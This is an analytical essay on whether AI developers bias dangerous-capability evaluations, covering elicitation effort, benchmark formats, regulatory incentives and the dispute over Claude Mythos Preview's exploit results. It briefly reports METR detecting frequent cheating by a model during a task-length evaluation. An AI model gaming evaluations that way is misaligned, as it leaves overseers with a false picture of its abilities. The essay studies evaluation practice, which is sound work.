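Meta's test was clearly too weak, but a commercial motive doesn't explain this well. The highest-scoring model in the buffer overflow test belonged to OpenAI, and Meta had no obvious reason to make a competitor's model look harmless. Meta was giving away its own models' weights, so it could have benefited from a general finding that language models were bad at hacking. That may have influenced the test, but inexperience explains the result at least as well, since few people in early 2024 had much practice building scaffolds for hacking. The people who reran the test also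 worked for a competitor of Meta's.

Meta was probably still right that its model was not dangerous. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought the tools had to improve substantially before they could meaningfully help security researchers in their daily work. Stein-Perlman agrees with Meta's conclusion and objects only to the reasoning, which would have failed with a more capable model.

### How the format of a test can hide a gain

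A test can also miss an improvement when scores are high. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. When releasing o3 in April 2025, OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better at virology.

SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, which requires selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the two results in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and suggested that the easier version might have been saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between strong models.

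The harder format magnifies small differences in knowledge. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right with probability p^5. A model that is right about 81% of statements would score 35%, and one that is right about 85% would score 44%, so a four-point difference per statement becomes nine points on the test. When a question has a single correct answer, a model can often get it right by recognising one good option or eliminating the bad ones, even if it misunderstands the rest. Understanding the rest better would then not raise its score.

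The question sets also differed slightly, because OpenAI had used an early variant of the test. That may explain part of the discrepancy, but a few changed questions seem unlikely to create a gap between two models that had been exactly equal.

OpenAI's result didn't show the progress from one model to the next, which matters when a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one it already considers safe. The problem in this case wasn't a low score, since OpenAI's format gave both models higher scores than SecureBio's did. The case also doesn't show that OpenAI made too few attempts or withheld tools.

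Anthropic had already used the harder format for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and called it the most challenging variant. But OpenAI disclosed which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. OpenAI was also saying publicly at the time that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which it would have had little reason to say if it had chosen the easier format to conceal progress in biology.

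### Comparisons from 2026

The public comparisons of 2026 don't clearly show whether the gap between developers' and outsiders' scores has narrowed. Some of the old tests have become too easy to be informative. Claude Opus 4.6 has a score of 0.97 on RE-Bench on the same Stanford page that gives the old Claude model 0.09. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that the company's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomy. Anthropic had therefore based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, which outsiders can't rerun with a larger token budget as they could a test.

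Where developers and outsiders did score the same model, the developers often reported higher scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI found that the model did better on DeepSeek's own evaluations, which put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

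CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, had a similar result. The developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI wrote itself so that the model could not have seen the answers in training.

These gaps run in the opposite direction from those of 2025, but they concern general ability, which developers advertise. A developer wants a high score on a coding test and may want a low one on a test of bioweapons knowledge. The 2026 results are consistent with that incentive, but leaked test answers or different choices of benchmark could also explain them, and CAISI is an American agency judging its country's competitors. The results are weak evidence of whether developers have become better at eliciting dangerous capabilities.

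Developers' scores can also agree closely with outside testers' scores when the test leaves testers few choices. Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' scores on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, with its own. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch got 84.8%. For Grok 4, the developer reported 87.5% and Epoch got 87%. Both differences were within the margin of error. Developers are under considerable commercial pressure to score well on GPQA, so the agreement suggests that they don't simply make numbers up. But it doesn't show what they do on tests where they choose the scaffold, the number of attempts and the token budget.

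An outside evaluator's result can also depend heavily on a single scoring decision. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit with no model to sell, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured in human working time. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's July 2026 report on the evaluation. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

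The UK's AISI has no model to sell either, but its tests with low token caps also understated how fast models were improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in the best models' hacking abilities was about 60% steeper when tested with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If developers have also kept their token budgets fixed, the gap between what they measure and what their models can do has probably widened.

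### What would count as evidence of a motive

AISI's experience is a good reason not to infer a commercial motive from a low score. A low score can also result from a rushed launch, inexperience or a token limit kept for comparability. Google wrote that the hacking scores of its older model Gemini 1.5 Pro had risen significantly since it first reported them, probably because of further training and a better scaffold. A developer may also test a model under the limits its customers will face, which is reasonable if attackers can reach the model only through the product.

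Apparent signs of weak testing can mislead. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a larger token budget barely helped one model, even though it had regularly run out of tokens, which made the original budget look too small.

Comparing how hard one company tries on different tests is more informative. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark on which developers compete for customers, Google used a scaffold that made several attempts and had the model judge which was best. For AI research, where a high score could have required costly new safeguards, it first reported a score based on single attempts. A commercial bias would produce this kind of difference in effort.

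But this is a single pair of tests, and different teams may have run them. Most of the product scores in the same model card also came from single attempts. Google then raised its AI research score almost fivefold, which it could have avoided if it were set on reporting a low number.

Better evidence of commercial bias would come from how testing effort changes as a model approaches a capability threshold. An honest tester has good reason to test lightly when a model is far below the threshold and harder as the model gets closer. If commercial pressure were driving the tests, effort might stay flat or fall as a dangerous result became likely. To check this, an outsider would need the testing budgets that the developer set before it knew the results, for several models at different distances from the threshold. Records of reruns would also help, because they could show whether the developer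 stopped testing once it got the result it wanted.

The companies' 2025 disclosures point mildly the other way. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic seems to have tried hardest in biology, where it was most worried. It used a helpful-only model when one was available, chose the best of several answers, and brought in outside experts. It then warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for hacking, and promised more frequent tests. Both companies were describing their own work, but the findings they published could cost them money.

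If a company's rules increase testing effort only near a threshold, and the first round of tests is too weak, the harder round may never take place even though the company follows its rules. Anthropic would run its hardest hacking exercises only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well enough on the medium ones, or if experts judged that it gave unskilled attackers significantly more ability. The model met neither condition. In the simulated networks, it tended to stop after extracting only part of the data, which better prompting might have corrected.

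None of the published cases includes the records needed to establish a motive. Reed and colleagues examined reports from three developers, and none gave full details of elicitation, so outsiders usually can't compare effort across models. The evidence supports the claim that developers have published scores well below what their models could achieve. Low effort is well established in Meta's case and possible in Anthropic's, while Google's low score seems to have come mostly from how it counted attempts.

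A developer that wants a reassuring conclusion may not need a low score. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies got high scores and didn't explain why their models were still safe. OpenAI's Deep Research, for example, solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, and OpenAI did not say what score would have shown danger. Anthropic wrote of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one set of biology questions could no longer rule out dangerous ability because it had become too easy. It then reported that its next models, Claude 4, were below the threshold on the same questions and did not mention the earlier warning.

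## Why a developer might push a test too far or overstate its result

Upward bias in dangerous-capability testing comes from the conditions of the test, the choice of which results to publish, or the conclusions the developer draws from them. A high score isn't suspicious in itself. If a model took over a simulated network, it can take over that network, whatever its developer stands to gain.

### How a result can come out too high

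The simplest way to raise a score is to make the task easier than the real one. A simulated network may have nobody watching for intruders, the target software may run with its defences switched off, or the prompt may name the file that contains the flaw. Testers often have good reasons for these shortcuts, since they learn very little from a test that every model fails. The shortcuts become a source of bias when the developer describes the result as if the model had faced a real target.

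Testers can also spend more than the reference actor could, for example by running a task many times. A model that solves a task in 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 99% chance in 460. That many attempts can still be realistic in hacking, because at AISI's average of about $10 for a long attempt, 460 would cost $4,600, which many criminals could pay. In biology, the same number would be much less realistic for a beginner, who couldn't tell which of 460 protocols was sound.

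Human help is easy to overlook. An expert who rewrites the prompt after each failure, or tells the model which of its ideas to pursue, supplies part of the skill. If the developer leaves this help out of its report, readers will credit the model with the expert's judgement.

A developer can raise a model's reported score without changing the test by reporting results selectively, since a model's best run can score far above its average. Publishing the best score is fair if the developer says how many runs it made, but not if it presents that score as typical.

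Studies with several parts offer a similar opportunity. If a developer checks whether a model helps people with five separate stages of making a weapon, and each check has a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one will come out positive by luck about 23% of the time. OpenAI corrected for this when it studied whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological attacks, but the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), thinks it made the wrong correction. By his account, GPT-4 improved students' performance at three stages and experts' at all five. OpenAI set a significance threshold for each stage that was five times stricter than it would have used for a single test, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task, and that the experts' combined improvement was significant.

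Chan's objection is reasonable, but a developer could abuse either method by waiting to see the data and then choosing the method that gave the answer it wanted.

Many claims of danger are comparisons, such as that a new model hacks far better than the last one. A developer can inflate the difference by making less effort to get good results from the older model. Chan found two lopsided comparisons in product announcements. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when prompted to reason step by step, and compared this with scores other models got without such a prompt. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with old scores for the original GPT-4, although the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks they shared. Chan thought Anthropic's choice was understandable and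 its conclusion roughly right.

Training data that happens to contain the test answers will also raise a score, and the developer may not know about it.

Finally, a developer can overstate the result of a sound test by measuring a narrow skill correctly and then claiming a broad one. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, recommends asking what exactly a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide mostly concerns claims about reasoning, but it says the method also works for claims about risk. For example, a test might show that a model can find a certain kind of flaw in source code. Whether criminals could use the model to shut down a hospital also depends on whether the hospital runs the flawed software, whether the flaw is reachable from outside, whether the attackers can exploit it, and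 whether anyone notices in time. If each of these four conditions had an independent 50% chance of favouring the attackers, the attack would succeed about 6% of the time.

### Too much effort, or too strong a claim

Over-elicitation is not the same as overstatement, which means making a claim of danger stronger than the results support, whatever the effort.

Suppose ten experts spend a month getting a model to write a working exploit. The developer has over-elicited if it announces that an amateur could do the same with this model. It has overstated the result if it describes the experts' work accurately but adds that no computer network is now safe. If it only describes the work accurately, it has done neither, however much it spent on the test.

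When a test finds no dangerous capability, more effort makes the result stronger evidence of safety. A month of failed attempts by ten experts is much better evidence than an afternoon of failed attempts by an intern. Too much effort is a problem only when the model succeeds and the reader needs to know who else could have made it succeed.

Over-elicitation is also harder for an outsider to detect than overstatement. Detecting it requires the budget, the prompts and a record of who helped. Anyone can detect overstatement by comparing the announcement with the results, provided the developer publishes both. Overstatement takes almost no effort, since a marketing department can exaggerate a result that the testers measured correctly.

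### Danger as a sign of power

In Chan's examples, OpenAI chose methods that raised a score it was advertising and made its models look less dangerous in biology. That is what one would expect if developers want to look capable and harmless. To argue that tests are biased toward finding danger, one needs a reason why a developer would want to look dangerous.

One reason is that a dangerous model seems capable. A model that can find security holes in a bank's software can probably also help the bank write it, so customers who can't judge a model themselves may treat a warning as a recommendation. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects this theory, summarising it as the idea that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for your business.

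Investors may draw the same conclusion. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, linked the two companies' September warnings to their need for money before going public. Governments are also customers, and they may consult the company whose model has alarmed them. But they can also respond with restrictions, as happened to Anthropic in June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accused Anthropic of using fear to sell Claude Mythos Preview.

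Uljan Sharka, the founder of the European AI company Domyn, goes much further. In VandeHei (2026), *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, he says that AI has stopped improving, that the laboratories train their models to produce the frightening behaviour, and that talk of doom props up the companies' valuations while they try to build something that matches the talk. Sharka sells a competing product, and he is wrong that AI has stopped improving. AISI, which has no model to sell, has found large and continuing gains in hacking ability.

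The accusation of staged behaviour is harder to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI reply that their fears come from private tests and from models that Sharka has never seen. That may well be true, but the public would have to trust the evidence that Sharka is disputing. Sharka's only evidence, as VandeHei reports it, is his experience of building AI systems. Training a model to misbehave and then presenting the behaviour as spontaneous would be an extreme case of unreported human help.

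### When a warning is believable

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal like this is credible only if it costs more to those who lack the quality than to those who have it. In his example, employers can't see which workers are productive, so they pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. If employers require 1.5 units, a more productive worker will spend 0.75 to earn 1 more, but a less productive worker won't, because the same education would cost 1.5. Employers can then tell who is productive by looking at education, even if it teaches nothing useful.

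Withholding a product is not a credible signal of a model's power, because a developer with an excellent model gives up many sales by doing so, while a developer with a mediocre one gives up few. A company that lacks the computing capacity to serve more customers gives up even fewer. An announcement that a model is too dangerous to release should therefore not by itself persuade anyone that the model is good.

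A developer's claim about the strength of a model it is withholding can become persuasive if outsiders get to use the model. Inviting a government institute or forty companies to try it carries little risk if the model is as strong as the developer says, but is embarrassing if it isn't. The outside testing then makes the claim credible, and withholding the model adds little to that credibility.

Withholding a model is better evidence of caution. If everyone already knows that the model would sell well, a careful company and a careless one would lose the same sales by withholding it, but the careful company also values the harm it prevents, so it loses less overall, as Spence's condition requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes this kind of appeal, saying that Anthropic, which he runs, has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.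 In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it loses out in the near term, and says that at other times it doesn't.

Restraint may also cost a company less money than it appears to. In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, says that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is very weak evidence, especially for shares that had fallen below their issue price a week earlier. But if investors regularly reward a company for holding back, doing so is not much of a sacrifice and reveals less about the company's motives.

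This argument assumes an audience that reasons as carefully as the employers in Spence's model. Journalists, shareholders and officials may simply be impressed by a test result, in which case an unreliable signal would help the developer as much as a reliable one.

### The payoff model with a larger reward

In the earlier payoff model, finding a danger gave the developer a benefit of V = 10 and a cost of C = 50, and extra testing was worth −2.6. If the signalling argument is right, V could be much larger. If V is 60 and nothing else changes, extra testing is worth 0.08 × (60 − 50 + 20) − 1 = 1.4, so the developer now has a reason to test harder.

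The extra effort is still worth 35 to society, and a vain developer will make it when a modest one wouldn't. But the model so far includes only real dangers. Suppose the developer can also announce a danger that doesn't exist, taking the same precautions and getting the same applause. A false alarm is then worth V − C to the developer.

| Reward for a finding (V) | Value of extra testing | Value of a false alarm |
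|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.6 | −40 |
| 45 | 0.2 | −5 |
| 60 | 1.4 | 10 |

When V, the reward for finding danger, is between 42.5 and 50, the developer gains from testing thoroughly but not from raising a false alarm. Above 50, it profits from announcing danger whether or not there is any. The numbers are hypothetical, but the gap between the two thresholds would exist whenever missing a real danger costs the developer enough to justify paying for the extra tests. Some reward for finding danger is therefore healthy, and the developer has an incentive to report a false danger only when the reward exceeds the cost of acting on the finding.

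The risk of exposure weakens the incentive to raise a false alarm. If a false alarm had a 10% chance of coming to light, and exposure cost the developer 100, the expected loss of 10 would cancel the gain of 10. But a developer that announces a danger and then sells the model without extra safeguards collects V while avoiding most of C, which is profitable even when V is only 10. A warning therefore deserves more suspicion when the company issuing it has not changed how it sells the product.

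### The regulatory moat

Other critics say that the reward comes from regulation. A regulatory moat consists of rules that burden a firm's rivals more than the firm itself and so protect its market position. For a developer to exaggerate a test result in order to get one, all of these premises have to hold:

1. An alarming test result makes strict rules more likely.
2. The rules would apply to the developer's rivals.
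3. Complying would cost those rivals a larger share of their income.
4. The developer would gain more from its rivals' difficulties than it spent on complying.
5. Its expected gain would exceed the cost of announcing that its own model is dangerous.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how the fourth premise can be true. A firm can profit from something that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs enough that they have to charge more or produce less. The firm can then raise its own price, and it comes out ahead if the price rises by more than its average cost. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business, or sell at a loss first as it would in a price war. Fixed costs suit this purpose because they take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue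 would spend 0.04% of it, and a company with $500 million would spend 4%.

In a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle explained how moral and financial motives can combine to support a regulation. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers had a financial reason to support the same laws, because legal sellers had to close. Yandle's theory applies even if the Baptists are sincere and the law is good. In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers, though a company founded by people worried about AI could be both.

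David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has made the accusation most persistently. In August 2026, he said that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow, at the expense of startups and open models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). He repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay, which called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to build the next. Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and argued that they would be too much for small custom models (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists own shares in startups.

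Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes from nearly the opposite political position, in favour of regulation. Karpf points out that when Anthropic proposed that everyone slow down, it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone could help the leader stay ahead.

### Whether the rules spare small rivals

Current laws don't fit well with the argument that regulation gives large developers a moat against smaller competitors. New York's RAISE Act applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold for its main requirement, a published safety framework. It also places lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, on any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever its revenue, but few small companies can afford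 to train such a model. Lawfare notes that Amodei cites both laws as examples of regulation that spares smaller laboratories, and that startups disagree.

The startups' own investors had asked for something similar. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue for thresholds based on revenue rather than on computation or training cost, because revenue better reflects whether a company can afford lawyers. They also object that computing gets cheaper every year and that startups build on models other companies have already paid to train, so a regulator who added up everyone's costs could treat a small firm as a large one.

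A revenue threshold can still apply to a young company that grows quickly. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* mentions one with few employees that was earning at a rate of $500 million a year after about 15 months, which would put it in the same category as Google under California's law. That is a real burden, but the moat argument is usually about struggling newcomers, and a company with sales on that scale isn't one.

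Future laws could place a greater burden on small companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes independent evaluation, a security programme and government power to block dangerous models. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending threshold would cover a company that had raised billions and sold nothing, but it would be unlikely to cover a small one.

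Sacks objects to the computation limit, which he puts at about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In October, when a draft bill written by Anthropic leaked, he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A low computation limit does little harm to small firms as long as a separate test of company size protects them. Without that test, Sacks would have a strong point. Even with it, a size limit set in dollars will catch more companies as the industry grows, unless someone raises it.

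Safety advocates attacked the same draft for the opposite reason. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes. The two complaints could both be right, because a law that required paperwork from everyone but almost never blocked a leading model would do a lot to protect leading companies from competitors. But it would be odd for a company trying to frighten the government into strict regulation to ask for a high bar for blocking models.

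Amodei's November proposals also give mixed evidence. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that companies that comply with a federal law should still be open to lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules. A company trying to protect itself would usually ask for immunity. Yet different rules in many states would multiply the fixed costs that hurt small firms most. Kahn reports Amodei's general defence that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller competitors, with exemptions for companies with low revenue or less capable models.

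A developer that wanted regulation to limit its competition would more plausibly target open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, than startups. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, so a rule requiring safeguards to stay in place could prevent any developer, large or small, from releasing one. That would remove some of the cheapest competition that Anthropic and OpenAI face. The rule might also be sensible. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise. They would want the same rule as a developer trying to limit competition, and the only way to judge it would be to assess how dangerous open models are. A developer seeking such a rule for commercial reasons would therefore have more reason to exaggerate the results of tests on its rivals' open models than on its own models.

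The fifth premise is the weakest. The thresholds in these laws depend on computation and company size, so a test result can't bring a rival under them. An alarming result can help only by making a new law more likely, and every large developer would share the benefit of that law. Suppose strict rules would be worth 150 to each of four leading companies, and one frightening result raises the chance of getting them by two percentage points. The company that announced the result would gain 3 on average, while the safeguards and lost sales would cost it 50. Speeches and essays about the dangers of AI in general cost far less and don't commit the company to holding back a product, so they are a better way to seek rules that keep out competitors than rigging a hacking test.

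### Sincere people can exaggerate too

Alexander calls all these stories of corporate plots "clearly false", partly because experts with no company to promote are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 10% or higher. Some people have also given up money to raise the alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, risking $2 million in shares. Alexander's other main argument is that the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

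This is good evidence against Sharka's claim that the companies are simply lying. But someone who sincerely believed something in 2013 can still profit from it in 2026, so the evidence is weaker against Karpf, who is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine and objects to Anthropic's power anyway.

Alexander's evidence hardly bears on how a developer runs a particular test. A survey about human extinction can't show whether a team gave its model a realistic budget, or whether the press release matched the results. Sincerity may even make upward bias more likely. A team that expects its model to be dangerous may rerun a test that finds little danger and accept an alarming result straight away, which is motivated stopping in reverse. Its members might also feel that a little exaggeration is justified if it makes the public take a real problem seriously. The evidence does give a reason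 not to assume a commercial motive when a developer announces something frightening, because honest worry would often lead to the same announcement. Checking whether the announcement is accurate still requires looking at the test.

### Precaution without proof

A developer may also treat a model as dangerous before establishing that it is. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. The company said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that required these measures, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out online tasks, a "High" rating in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence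 that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Neither company overstated its results, because neither said that its tests had shown the danger. Adding safeguards without proof of danger can be rational. In the payoff model, society loses 50 from safeguards and 500 from a missed danger, so safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. Claiming that the model *is* dangerous requires a much higher probability. When the probability falls between these two levels, a developer should add safeguards but should not claim to have found a dangerous capability.

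Overstatement often happens after the test, when a journalist or salesperson turns "we could not rule it out" into "it can help to build a bioweapon". A developer that benefits from the confusion may be slow to correct it.

A precautionary rating can also become a way to avoid testing. Once a company has decided to apply the safeguards, it has less reason to pay for the difficult experiments that would show whether they are necessary. If it gives every new model the same high rating, the public can't tell from the ratings whether the danger is growing. OpenAI avoided this with Astra in 2026, when it tightened security first and then kept testing until it had an answer.

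## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it was too good at hacking to sell to the general public. Critics soon accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. This accusation is easier to check than most, because Anthropic published detailed results and several outsiders tried the model.

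### What Anthropic claimed and what it sold

Anthropic made the boldest claims in its public announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It wrote that the model had discovered thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had almost never turned a flaw into a working attack on its own, while Mythos Preview often did. They also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woken up to a complete exploit.

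Attackers could use the same skills, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing, companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations to the 50 or so already in the programme, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

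Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview's abilities and risks, states in a footnote that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Because Anthropic restricted the model at its own discretion, admirers can attribute the decision to caution and critics can attribute it to showmanship.

Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reported that the public could buy a model of the same class two months later. This was Claude Fable 5, which the US government briefly forced off the market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that requests about cybersecurity went to a different model, Opus 4.8. The June launch therefore doesn't show that the April warning was false. Anthropic had said in April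 that it hoped to sell models of this class once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

### The charge of hype

Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, called the announcement "fear-based marketing" on a podcast. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes his comparison with a company that builds a bomb and then offers its chosen customers a bomb shelter for $100 million. Altman argued that some people want to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear is the most effective way to justify it. Anthropic was actually giving away $100 million in credit, not charging that amount, though free credit is also a common way to win customers who will pay later.

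Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, had no product to protect. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say" and recommended an analysis by the security expert Heidy Khlaaf. He also quoted a friend in cybersecurity who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not evaluate the model and didn't know how much humans had helped it. Marcus had not used the model either, and he credited Anthropic for holding it back.

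The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer made the most detailed criticism in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, concluding that the threat was "ALL marketing and no real results". He complained that Anthropic's three April documents cited one another and that no partner had confirmed a specific finding. In July, Crilly (2026) reported in *Security expert* that another specialist considered the warnings pure hype.

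Other independent observers disagreed. The software developer Simon Willison read the same documents on the day they appeared and titled his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

### The Firefox exploit test

Ottenheimer's best evidence comes from Anthropic's own system card. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. A crash shows only that the software has a fault. The model had to turn a crash into an exploit that could run its own code and copy a secret file. It made five attempts for each group, or 250 in all.

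The test was easier than a real attack. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine running by itself, without the sandbox that stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the bugs in version 148.

Anthropic found that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. It then removed those bugs and repeated the test. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the test, transcribes the results from the system card's charts as follows. "Any success" includes attempts in which the model gained only partial control.

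| Model | All bugs: full success | All bugs: any success | Two bugs removed: full success | Two bugs removed: any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

So the fall from 72% to 4.4% is real. Carlini and colleagues reported the 72% result as 181 working exploits, against two for Opus 4.6. Most of the 181 were repeats of the same two attacks, though a reader could easily imagine 181 different ones. In total, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

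Ottenheimer goes too far, though, in arguing that without the two bugs, Mythos Preview was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6. If the second test also had 250 attempts, Mythos Preview fully succeeded 11 times and Sonnet twice. Assuming independent attempts, two equally good models would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Mythos Preview also gained at least partial control seven times as often as Sonnet.

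An attacker needs only one way in, so picking out the bug that is easiest to exploit is part of the skill. The 72.4% figure fairly measures how reliably the model could attack this engine when it contained an easily exploitable flaw, and the 4.4% figure fairly measures how reliably it could do so when only harder flaws remained. Neither figure measures the model's chance of breaking into an up-to-date browser with its sandbox on.

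### What small models found when shown the code

AISLE, a security startup with its own AI system for finding bugs, tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an outsider take complete control of a machine running a file-sharing service. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE isolated the function containing the flaw, gave it to eight models, told them that its input came from the network, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

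Critics took this as proof that Mythos Preview was nothing special. But AISLE had told the models which function to examine, and finding the right function is much of the work of finding a flaw. At a reader's suggestion, AISLE then ran six of the models three times each on the flawed function and three times each on the repaired one. The models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18.

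A false alarm rate like that would make the models nearly useless for searching a large program unaided. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain serious flaws. A model that flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would produce 10 real warnings and 6,660 false ones. The rate is probably lower on ordinary code, because freshly repaired functions look more like flawed ones than most code does, but even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false warnings alongside the 10 real ones.

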